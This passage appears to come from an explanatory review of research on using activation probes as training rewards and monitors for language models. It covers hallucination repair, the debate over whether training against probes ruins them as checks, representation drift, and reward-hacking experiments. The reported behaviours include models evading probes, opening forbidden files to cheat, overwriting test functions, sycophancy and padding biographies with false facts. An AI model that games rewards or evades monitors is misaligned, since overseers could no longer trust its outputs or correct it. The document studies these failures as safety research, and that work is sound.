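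Results from during training show why this was necessary. After 60 steps, the policy successfully retracted 50% of the false claims the monitor had flagged and corrected only 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The total had barely changed, so the later training mainly taught the policy to correct false claims instead of retracting them. It also improved the policy's first drafts, which had been no more accurate at step 60 than at the start.

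### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

A policy could raise its score by writing better repairs, or by changing its activations so that the probe scores the same repair higher. To prevent the second, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model that processes the policy's text. The copy's activations for a given repair stay the same even if the policy's own activations change.

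The policy could still learn wording that the probe scores too highly. The judge's tests rule out some of it, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model's token probabilities discourages more of it. The reference was the starting model for the first 192 training steps and a copy of the partly trained policy after that. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes, but they accept that further training might change this.

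After training, the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained policy's own. Either way, about 55% of the correctly flagged claims were fixed or properly retracted. Developers could therefore drop the frozen copy after training and halve the parameters they have to store. But choosing a repair depends only on the order of the scores, so this test would not detect a loss of calibration like the one in the bluffing puzzle models.

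### Where the 58% comes from

The table gives the average number of false claims per answer over three random seeds. The first column is for the untrained Gemma with the same monitor and one attempt at each repair. The second is for the trained policy with the best of 32 repairs.

| False claims per answer | Untrained model with monitor | Trained model with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Without repairs in the text | 17.5 | 15.8 |
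| With repairs in the text | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| Resolved by repairs | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| True claims wrongly given up | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Left at the end | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Reduction from 17.5 | 31% | 58% |

For the trained model, the fall in the count from 17.5 to 15.8 accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Placing repairs in the text as the model writes lowers the count to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 points. The repairs themselves account for the last 13 points, after subtracting the true claims they damaged.

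The 10-point improvement is a side effect, because training rewarded only the repairs, not the original answers. The policy made almost as many claims per answer after training as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less.

The 35 points come from a change in what the model writes after a repair. Prasad and colleagues suggest that correcting an early error prevents later claims from building on it, and that corrections in its own answer may make the model more careful in general. With repairs in the text, answers had 59 claims instead of 64, but the share that were false fell from 28% to 16%, so having fewer claims explains little of the improvement.

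Much of this effect occurs without training. The untrained model resolved only about 21% of the false claims that the monitor correctly flagged, yet inserting its mostly poor repairs still cut the number of false claims in the text from 17.5 to 13.0. Interrupting the text may matter more than the content of the repairs. Inserting similar interruptions after randomly chosen claims would test this, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

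The reward can account for at most about 27 points, the rise from 31% to 58%. Choosing the best of 32 repairs accounts for one to two of those points, because the trained policy reached about 57% with a single attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples used to train the reward probes reached 39%, in a test with one seed, and did not make the model's first drafts more accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added something that the labeled examples alone did not.

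### When the monitor is wrong

At its threshold of 0.7, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 on the trained model's answers with repairs in the text. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but the claims it scored there had been marked out by Gemini. In use, it scored claims marked out by the localization probe, based on the trained policy's activations.

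Of the 7.4 errors left in an average answer, about 4.2 are false claims that the monitor missed, so better repairs would not help with them. Another 2.3 are claims the monitor flagged but the policy failed to repair. The remaining 0.9 are true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake and the policy withdrew.

Before training, Gemma defended more than a third of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, but afterwards it defended almost none. This happened because Gemma always received a reward of 0 for defending a claim, even when the claim was true. The reward probes could not correct for this because they were trained only on repairs to false claims.

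If the model wrongly withdraws a claim in a biography, a reader can look the claim up. On a question nobody can check, the model's disagreement with the monitor might be the only sign that the monitor made a mistake, and this reward trains the model not to disagree. A reward for defending true claims might preserve that disagreement.

Prasad and colleagues print 20 randomly chosen repairs, which show the policy's tendency to give way. Gemini graded seven as fixed and four as correct retractions. In several of the failures, the policy denied too much. It rightly doubted the details it had given about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a Supreme Court case on taxing dividends, but also suggested that the case did not exist. It did the same with *Carlson v. Green*, another Supreme Court case, and the well-known algorithm Soft Actor-Critic.

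Five of the seven successful corrections replaced a false detail with something vaguer. For example, after citing a nonexistent 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, the policy wrote that Valiant had published the ideas in research papers. The correction is true and better than a false citation, but the reader still doesn't know which paper to look for.

In about 3% of answers, a repair disrupted the rest of the text. An answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* began with a good correction. Later the policy wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting its statements.

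### Choosing among many repairs

Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes without training the model. Gemma wrote up to 256 repairs for each flagged claim. The researchers took the most common action among them and chose the repair of that type with the highest probe score. For comparison, they had Gemma rate the same repairs from 1 to 10.

This table gives the share of correctly flagged claims that each method resolved, averaged over three seeds:

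| Method | Fixed | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Best of 256, chosen by Gemma's ratings | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Best of 256, chosen by the probes | 14% | 20% | 34% |

The paper's text reports a lead of nearly 15 percentage points for the probes, but its detailed results give about 12.6. Most of the lead comes from corrections, where the probes more than tripled the success rate and Gemma's ratings hardly changed it. Gemma therefore wrote good corrections more often than its ratings could identify them.

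Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the repairs that Gemma cannot express when asked. However, the correction probe learned from about 490,000 graded examples, while the judge received only instructions. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one. The probe could also have learned how acceptable repairs are usually worded, which is visible in the text.

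In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a policy with Gemma's own ratings as the reward, and the policy became more prone to hallucinate. The team considered the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method. The probes were clearly a better source of reward than Gemma's ratings, but Gemma is a weak baseline because it has only 12 billion parameters and had no web search.

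Training made selecting the best of several repairs much less useful. A single repair from the trained policy resolved 52% of correctly flagged claims, well above the rate for the best of 256 repairs from the untrained policy. Choosing the best of 32 from the trained policy raised the rate only to 55%.

### The price of a reward

Over the first 300 training steps, the reward probes and their accompanying judges scored about 9.8 million repairs, which cost Prasad and colleagues $3,818 in computation. They estimate that scoring the repairs with Gemini would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much, based on one web search per repair at $35 per thousand searches.

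The estimate for Gemini leaves out the cost of running the model itself. It also assumes that training on Gemini's grades would take as many steps as training on the probe's scores, although a more accurate reward might train the policy in fewer.

Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. Gemini graded about 659,000 repairs to train the two reward probes. At the same price per search, that grading would cost about $23,000, bringing the probes' total to about $27,000 and reducing their cost advantage to about 13 to 1 for a single training run. A developer who reused the probes in later runs would pay for the labels only once. Labels for the monitoring probes would add more, but the pipeline needs those probes whichever model grades the repairs.

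### Side effects

On ten standard benchmarks, the trained policy scored within about one percentage point of the starting model, except on MMLU, where it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of these tests were poorly suited to detecting a decline. On MATH, for example, the starting model scored only 23.3% in the team's run, while Google reports 83.8%. Prasad and colleagues think differences in prompting and in how the software extracts answers may explain the gap. If the software missed many correct answers, it could also have hidden a decline.

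In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. But these answers contained no repairs. In the version that achieved the 58% reduction, the monitor flags about six claims per answer, and the text breaks off at each one for a remark such as "...actually, let me check that." Nobody tested whether readers would like that version. Goodfire has published a viewer with full answers from before and after training, but only for selected questions.

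### Why a model might not use what it knows

If Gemma's activations contain evidence that a claim is false, it is not obvious why Gemma writes the claim at all. Prasad and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- *The task is unclear.* People also ask models to write fiction, where inventing details is the point, so the model may not be sure that it should stick to facts.
- *Training rewarded the wrong thing.* Checking facts is expensive, so earlier training may have favoured fluent, confident answers whether or not they were true.
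- *The parts are poorly connected.* The model may check facts in one part of its computation without passing the result to the part that writes the claim.

They present these reasons as guesses, but the experiment provides some evidence about the first two. An unclear task cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma remained poor at recognising good repairs when asked directly to grade them. The second reason fits the finding that rewarding accurate repairs also improved the policy's first drafts, since changing the incentives alone changed its behaviour. Testing the third would require tracing the information through the model's layers.

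Timing could also be part of the answer. The classification probe reads a claim after the model has written it. When Gemma was about to write "2005", it had not yet processed that date as part of the sentence, so a signal that the date was wrong may have appeared in its activations only afterwards. People also often recognise a wrong answer that they could not have avoided giving. If this is what happens, Gemma may have had no such signal to ignore when it chose the date, and the natural remedy is to let the model correct the claim after writing it.

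Some of the probes' success may also come from error rates in the labels, such as how often Gemma makes up academic citations, rather than from information in its activations about whether a particular claim is true.

### One grader for the labels and the results

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers, using the same prompts and search tool. A repair that Gemini wrongly accepts can therefore earn a high reward in training and count as a success in the results. If Gemini wrongly accepted a certain style of repair, and training raised the share of repairs in that style from 2% to 12%, the measured success rate would rise by 10 percentage points with no real improvement.

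One of the 20 printed examples shows how lenient the grader could be. The policy had named a nonexistent perfumer at the Brazilian company Natura. In its correction, it wrote that the company relied on teams and outside firms instead of one identifiable perfumer. Gemini searched and found a prominent perfumer on Natura's staff, but still accepted the correction as a fair description.

Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples of Gemini's labels and grades by hand, repeating the web searches themselves, but they do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini. Having people or an unrelated model grade the final answers would be a stronger test.

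The experiment shows that probes can reproduce an expensive grader's verdicts cheaply enough to serve as a training reward. It does not test whether they would work where no grader exists. The test questions covered only biography, medicine, citations and law, all of which were also in the training data.

A developer could modify the experiment to come closer to the uncheckable case by training the probes on verdicts from a grader without web search, then evaluating the policy with a grader that has it. If the policy improved according to the first grader but not the second, it would have learned to satisfy an overseer who couldn't check its claims. Leaving whole subjects out of the probes' training labels would instead test whether the reward still works on kinds of claims that nobody has graded.

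The pipeline's design would also have to change for research proposals, because it is built for errors that occur in a particular phrase and can be corrected with a short remark.

### Attempts on other tasks

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the hallucination experiment, but several projects have used related rewards in other settings. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes training models on their internal representations to reduce sycophancy, reward hacking and harmful answers. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to systems that look up documents before answering. A small frozen critic computes part of the reward from features of the model's attention. This task is easier to check than free recall because a grader can compare the answer with the documents.

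*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write practice tasks for other models, and a probe on a frozen reference model scores each task. A probe that is accurate and well calibrated on held-out examples can still be a poor reward if it gives nearly the same score to every task the model currently writes, because subtracting the average score then leaves almost nothing to learn from. The project therefore used the probe's output before the sigmoid as the reward, which widens the gap between scores of 0.97 and 0.99 to the gap between 3.5 and 4.6.

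Other attempts have failed. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers scored a simulated robot's possible actions by features of its control model's activations. They could easily find actions that scored much higher than random ones, but choosing those actions did not make the robot succeed more often.

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied an arithmetic game in which a program can check every solution. A linear probe on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

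## Whether training on a probe destroys it as a check

A probe that played no part in training can serve as a check on the finished model. Using a probe's score as a reward can improve a policy, as it did for factual claims, but many safety researchers think that training on a probe ruins it as a check, and that developers should keep probes for audits.

### The argument for holding probes back

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in *AGI Ruin* (2022) why training on a probe could destroy it as a check. Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts, he wrote, but also favours unaligned ones that are "harder to detect".

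In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes quotes his rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). It tells developers to train a model only on what it produces, never on how it produces it or on what their tools reveal about how. Mowshowitz thinks that training on those tools would soon make them useless for catching misbehaviour. The argument has three steps:

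- *Evasion*: training against a detector rewards good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that the detector misses.
- *Lost independence*: after such training, a good score is no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well.
- *Reservation*: developers should therefore use detectors for auditing and keep them out of training.

Goodfire's plans to train models using their internals made the argument more pressing. In February 2026 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research...*. One critic in the comments objected mainly to Goodfire possibly selling these methods to frontier AI companies, arguing that interpretability tools have to remain a "held-out test set for alignment". Another argued that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still inspect its written reasoning, and one who trains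 on that reasoning can still inspect its activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing left to inspect. This critic also expected companies to assume that a useful technique was harmless until somebody proved otherwise.

### Selecting with a probe and training on it

Suppose a policy writes 100 candidate answers, and 10 of them are right. A probe that passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. But it passes 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so only half of the answers it passes are right. That is still much better than picking an answer at random, which would be right 10% of the time. If a second probe had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 90% of the answers that passed both would be right.

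*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) applies the same rates to whole models. A developer has many training methods, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. If the developer tests every finished model and discards those that fail, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the training loss, and any misaligned model can pass after a small change to its weights, the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays near 10%.

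The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If people in the street are asked to translate a sentence, whoever can do it will usually be a French speaker. The test stops working if a poster announces the sentence beforehand, because anyone who can use a translation program can then pass.

In practice, training on a probe can do two things at once. It can raise the number of right answers, and it can raise the share of wrong answers that the probe passes. This table compares some possible outcomes for 100 answers, assuming that the probe always passes 90% of the right ones:

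| Case | Right answers | Wrong answers passed | Total passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the probe | 10 | 10% | 18 | 50% |
| Training only improves the answers | 40 | 10% | 42 | 86% |
| Training improves answers and teaches evasion | 40 | 60% | 72 | 50% |
| Training only teaches evasion | 10 | 90% | 90 | 10% |

In the mixed case, the policy has improved a great deal, but the probe has lost most of its value. Before training, a right answer was nine times as likely to pass the probe as a wrong one, and now it is only one and a half times as likely. An overseer could discover this by checking a sample if the answers were hard but possible to check. When the answers can't be checked, the overseer sees only how many pass, and that number is highest when training has taught the policy only to evade the probe.

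To select a model at these rates, a developer would have to train between five and six on average before one passed, which is feasible for short answers but not for frontier models. The post also concedes that selection does little if good models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. Developers therefore have to decide which measures to train on and which to hold back.

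### Replies to the argument

Nanda responds to the worry about evasion by arguing that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers accept this when they score a model's answers, and he sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently. If a model can easily earn the reward by behaving well, fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the good behaviour.

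Goodfire designs its training to change what is easy for a model to learn, instead of blocking a solution that the rest of the training still favours. Its co-founder Tom McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam discuss this approach in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight in a network affected the loss. Their first demonstration was the work on hallucinations, in which the model being trained could earn reward just by withdrawing a doubtful claim.

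Nanda argues that interpretability includes many tools, so if training spoils a linear probe as an independent check, a nonlinear probe or some other tool may still work. If the probe in the reward stayed fixed, developers may also be able to fit a new one after training. He worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, because they push the model to become hard to probe at all.

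He also questions how much developers would gain by keeping these tools out of training, since he does not yet trust any lie detector. He wants researchers to find out when such training causes damage, but he does not claim that frontier companies should adopt the practice.

Byrnes accepts the argument for language models and thinks that straightforward training on their internals is almost certainly a very bad idea. His "highly contingent" defence applies to a different design, based on the human brain. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, because people feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering. Yet the distress does not directly teach people to believe that their friends are fine. In his account, rewards change what people want, while failed predictions change what they believe.

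In this design, rewards never directly change the beliefs that the detector reads. But Byrnes acknowledges that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that does not set off the detector, the reward makes that plan more common.

### Two ways to change a score

The dispute about evasion depends partly on how the probe's score enters training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, by Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, including McGrath, separates two effects. Suppose the probe detects something unwanted, so that training tries to lower its average score. Leaving out the paper's weighting of individual tokens, the gradient of that average is

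∇E[c(τ)] = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇c(τ)].

Here τ is an answer, π(τ) is the probability that the policy writes it, and c(τ) is the probe's score for it. ∇ is the direction of change in the policy's weights that increases a quantity fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The term with log π changes which text the policy produces, making high-scoring answers less likely. The term with ∇c changes the score of a given answer by changing the policy's activations on that answer.

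Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 60% of the time and a good one 40% of the time, and the probe scores the bad answer 0.8 and the good one 0.2. The average score is 0.56. If the policy learns to write the bad answer only 30% of the time, the average falls to 0.38. If its activations change instead, so that the bad answer also scores 0.2, the average falls to 0.20, even though the policy still writes the bad answer 60% of the time.

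Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the text term, because it treats the reward as a fixed number. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, as *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) explains in a review of the evidence. The activation term appears only if developers let gradients pass through the probe into the policy. They can choose among three arrangements:

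| Arrangement | What the gradient changes directly | Can the score for the same text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the probe | Text and activations | Yes, and training pushes it to change |
| Live reader without gradients | Text | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen reader | Text | No |

A live reader is a probe that runs on the policy's own activations. These change whenever the policy's weights do, so the probe's score for a given text can shift even when no gradient passes through the probe. A frozen reader runs on the activations of a fixed model, like the copy that scored Gemma's repairs. This gives a language model something like the separation that Byrnes describes, because training on the reward never changes the activations that the probe reads for a given text.

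Representation drift is a change in the policy's activations that alters the score for the same text. In text exploitation, the policy learns to write text that the probe scores wrongly, with no change in how the activations encode the property. A frozen reader rules out drift in the reward but does not prevent text exploitation.

Experimenters can separate changes in a model's activations from changes in the text it writes by running identical text through the model from before and after training. The review describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which the reward explicitly favoured harmful text that a probe would miss. About 30% of the effect remained when the text was identical, so most of it came from the model's choice of text.

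Drift can also occur when training uses no probe. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks in which copying the expected result into the code earned the most reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even though the reward did not use them. A new probe trained on the same kind of task still detected the copying perfectly. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase the drift. Keeping a probe out of training therefore does not guarantee that it will work afterwards, as the models that learned to bluff on logic puzzles also showed.

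### Where the information goes

When a probe stops working, the model may still encode the property in another form. Fel and colleagues examined this in an image classifier that had to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in its training photographs appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the classifier could succeed by looking only at the background. The researchers discouraged it from using the background, either with a penalty or by removing information from its activations, and then looked for the background in what was left. They found three kinds of change:

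- *It moves.* The background lies along a new direction, where a new linear probe can find it.
- *It becomes nonlinear.* No linear probe reads it well, but a nonlinear one does. In one test, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44, a new linear probe 0.59 and a nonlinear probe more than 0.98.
- *It disappears.* Even a new nonlinear probe fails, which suggests that this layer no longer encodes the background.

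A classifier that only needs to recognise birds can stop encoding the background without harm. But if a language model stopped encoding whether its answers were right, overseers could no longer use its activations to check them.

Fel and colleagues found the mildest kind of change in a language model, OLMo 3 7B. They trained it on human-preference-style data that normally makes it more sycophantic, but added a penalty for letting sycophancy influence which answer it preferred. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe still classified the replies perfectly.

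They also found some support for Nanda's worry about constant refitting. In a small artificial network, they removed an unwanted feature from the activations and updated the removed direction as training continued. With updates every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe could predict at least 90% of the feature's variation between updates. With updates every 10 steps or more often, it could predict less than 2%, but a nonlinear probe could predict 99% and the network kept using the feature. This is weak evidence about language models because the network is so simple, and removing a direction is more drastic than adding a score to a reward.

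Fitting a new probe also requires labels. The researchers had labels for backgrounds and sycophantic replies, so they could find the information again after training moved it. A developer who can't check the answers would lack such labels and would have to rely on easy-to-hard transfer again, this time on a model that training has changed.

### The forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tested all three arrangements on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, using a task that gave it a reason to cheat. The model had to combine numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target and prohibited opening a file that contained the exact number. A correct solution earned 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and less after that, so knowing the exact target could help the model earn more.

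With this reward alone, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

The researchers then subtracted an activation-based score from the reward. They compared each attempt's score with those of 31 others on the same problem, and an attempt scoring one standard deviation above the average lost up to 0.4 in reward. They trained one version of the detector on the model's own permitted and forbidden actions. They trained another on synthetic examples of honest and dishonest programming, so that version had to transfer to a new task. The frozen reader was a separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B.

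Every version nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and the models ended up solving 96–98% of problems honestly. Subtracting a score along a random direction did not have this effect. Discarding attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

To see whether the original probe still worked, the researchers gave each trained model text that the starting model had written:

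| Arrangement | Original probe's balanced accuracy after 150 updates | New linear probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the probe | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Live reader or frozen reader | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe started at 0.98 but ended up not much better than guessing after training passed gradients through it, even though the model had stopped cheating. A new probe could still read the information. Because the text stayed the same throughout, this test measures only representation drift and could not show whether a model had learned to write text that misled the probe.

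The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The starting model opened this file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After training with any of the activation-based scores, models opened it in at most 0.4% of episodes. Training with the frozen reader produced the highest share of honest solutions, 71%, compared with 48–60% for the models that read their own activations.

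These are good results, but honesty was unusually easy to learn here. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a policy that learned this could earn full reward without opening the file. Nanda and McGrath expect training on internals to work in this situation. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, the models had no honest way to earn a high reward, and they learned to evade some probes. Opening a file also leaves a record that anyone can check, and the comparison did not include the obvious alternative of penalising the recorded action directly.

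### Rewarding harmless answers

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues dropped the task reward and used the score from the activations as the only reward. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. During training, the models answered harmful requests and received a separate penalty for departing too far from a reference model's behaviour.

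For the arrangement with gradients, the researchers used a method by Libon and colleagues that refits a linear probe after every update. For the other two, they used the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers. A judge model then rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 on requests that had played no part in choosing which version of each model to keep:

| Arrangement | Harmfulness, Mistral / Llama | New safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
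|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Gradients through the probe | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Live reader without gradients | 0.01 / 0.02 | 72% / 73% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Frozen reader | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

When training did not pass gradients through the probe, the models gave almost no harmful answers and the original probe kept working. But the models also refused more safe requests. With the frozen reader, Mistral refused or failed to answer about a third of the new safe requests.

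The rows differ in both the detector and the gradients, so the table cannot show which damaged the original probe. Two further tests point to the gradients. When the researchers used the linear probe as an ordinary reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they took a training run based on a frozen reader and added a loss whose gradient passed through the probe, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. Each setting had only one run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

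In the runs with gradients, harmfulness had mostly moved to a new linear encoding. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC for Mistral was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher.

However, movement alone did not make a probe fail. Under the frozen reader, the direction between average harmful and safe activations turned by about 50 degrees in Mistral, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The direction in which a property changes the activations can differ from the direction a probe uses to detect it.

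### When the activations hold and the answers get worse

Fel and colleagues continued the runs with the frozen reader for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Training had gone well by three measures. The original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 at the end, the typical size of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the original, and harmfulness on the test requests stayed at 0.01.

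But the answers had become useless. Given a harmful request, the models filled the available space with moralising or strings of refusal phrases, some barely grammatical. They answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. This was text exploitation, because the policy had learned to produce text that the reader scored as harmless. Freezing the reader could not prevent it. Fel and colleagues suggest limiting the length of answers or how far the policy can move from its starting point. Runs that passed gradients through the probe also ended in degraded text, and the original probe no longer worked as a check.

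Neither the probe nor the harmfulness judge revealed the problem, since a rambling refusal is harmless. The count of safe requests answered revealed it because it measured something the reward left out. Anyone reading the answers would also have noticed the problem. But a research proposal that scored higher on the probe without being any better might look normal to a reader.

### Which steps of the argument survive

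Training on a probe can lead a model to evade it, but does not always do so. Cheating almost disappeared in the task with the forbidden file, where training could easily find an acceptable solution. In the long harmlessness runs, the policy kept earning a good score while its answers got worse. The likelihood of evasion depends on how strongly the rest of the training favours the unwanted behaviour and how long training continues.

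How much independence a probe loses when a model is trained against it depends much more on the training arrangement than Mowshowitz's rule allows. Letting gradients pass through the probe badly damaged it in both the cheating and the harmlessness experiments. With a live or frozen reader, the probe could still sort old text fairly well. Even so, a high score is poor evidence that a policy's new answers are good if the policy was trained to maximise that score, because it could have done so either by improving its answers or by writing text that exploits the probe.

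A complete ban on training with probes therefore does not follow, but developers do need to keep some measures out of training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes training on some measures while reserving others that do not fail in the same way. The reserved measures could include probes that use different data or layers, or new probes fitted after training. Whether such probes fail independently needs to be tested separately. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for frontier models, and most of the evidence for their optimistic conclusions comes from Goodfire, which sells this kind of technology.

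The case for keeping probes out of training is strongest when humans cannot check the answers, because a developer may have no way to measure how much training has damaged the probe. The developer could still use an untrained-on probe to choose which research proposals an expert should review, while keeping both the scores and the choices out of training. The probe might be wrong about many of the proposals, but the policy would not be trained on those errors.

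## Which probes hold up when used as a penalty

In Goodfire's task with the forbidden file, the model could earn full reward honestly once it noticed a simple pattern. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied tasks in which honest work was harder and a shortcut also earned reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and took reward away from any answer flagged by a monitor, which was either a probe or a judge.

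### Three tasks with a loophole

- *Coding*: the model solves programming problems. It earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. The shortcut is to replace the function that runs the tests.
- *Medical chat*: a patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is correct half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The shortcut is to agree with the patient.
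- *Biographies*: the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and gets scores for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counted twice. The shortcut is to pad the paragraph with false facts.

In every task, a good honest answer earned at least as much as the shortcut, and no prompt or earlier training encouraged the model to cheat. The researchers could check every answer, so they could tell when a monitor was wrong.

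Wong and colleagues ran each version of an experiment ten times with different seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. They used an attention probe on the policy's own activations, and no gradient passed through the probe's score. The probe was trained on examples from other settings: examples of deception for coding, sycophantic conversations for medical chat, and the hallucination labels of Obeso and colleagues for biographies. The judge was Qwen3 235B. Its prompt described how the task was scored and what reward hacking is, but did not mention the loophole. On the coding task, a flagged answer normally lost 3 points, as much as a correct program gained.

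A coding run counted as hacked if shortcuts outnumbered correct answers during training, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. The researchers also closed the loophole after training and measured how many problems the model could solve.

### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

Every coding run without a monitor ended in reward hacking, and so did most runs with a penalty from the probe or the judge. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

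For comparison, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Before training, the probe classified 76% of test answers correctly and the judge 86%. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing shortcuts and at preserving the model's ability to program.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for every claim in a biography, true or false, and loses 2 points for every claim a monitor flags. At the start, 10% of the policy's false claims are about schools. Two monitors each catch 90% of false claims at the start and never flag a true one. The first misses 10% of false claims at random. The second misses all false claims about schools, because its training data contained none, and catches the rest.

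| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught at the start | 90% | 90% |
| Average reward for a false claim about a school | −0.8 | +1 |
| Average reward for any other false claim | −0.8 | −1 |
| False claims caught if 95% are about schools | 90% | 5% |

With random errors, a false claim loses 0.8 points on average whatever its topic, so the policy can only do better by making fewer false claims. With systematic errors, false claims about schools earn a full point, and training makes them more common. The second monitor then catches very little, although neither the monitor nor the policy's activations for any given text have changed.

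Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer. By that definition, a probe with fixed weights reading a fixed model makes only systematic errors, because it always gives the same text the same score. The damage from these errors depends on whether the policy can learn to produce answers with the property that causes them.

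*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested how checker errors affect training by building specific errors into the checker for a simple task. In one test, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. An error that occurred only half the time did not spread, because the model gained too little from triggering it. The checker's overall error rate did not predict whether training would slow, stall or collapse.

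For random errors, there is a theory of how much a policy can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the quantity

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

In their model, learning goes in the right direction whenever J is above 0, and a smaller positive J only slows it. In their experiments on programming tasks, learning also reversed when J fell below 0.

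The same calculation for Wong and colleagues' monitors gives a J of 0.64 for the judge and 0.41 for the probe. An artificial monitor has a J of 0.40 at 70% accuracy and 0.80 at 90%. If the judge's errors had been random, it should have done clearly better than the 70% monitor, but it did no better.

Gupta and Joshi found that random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

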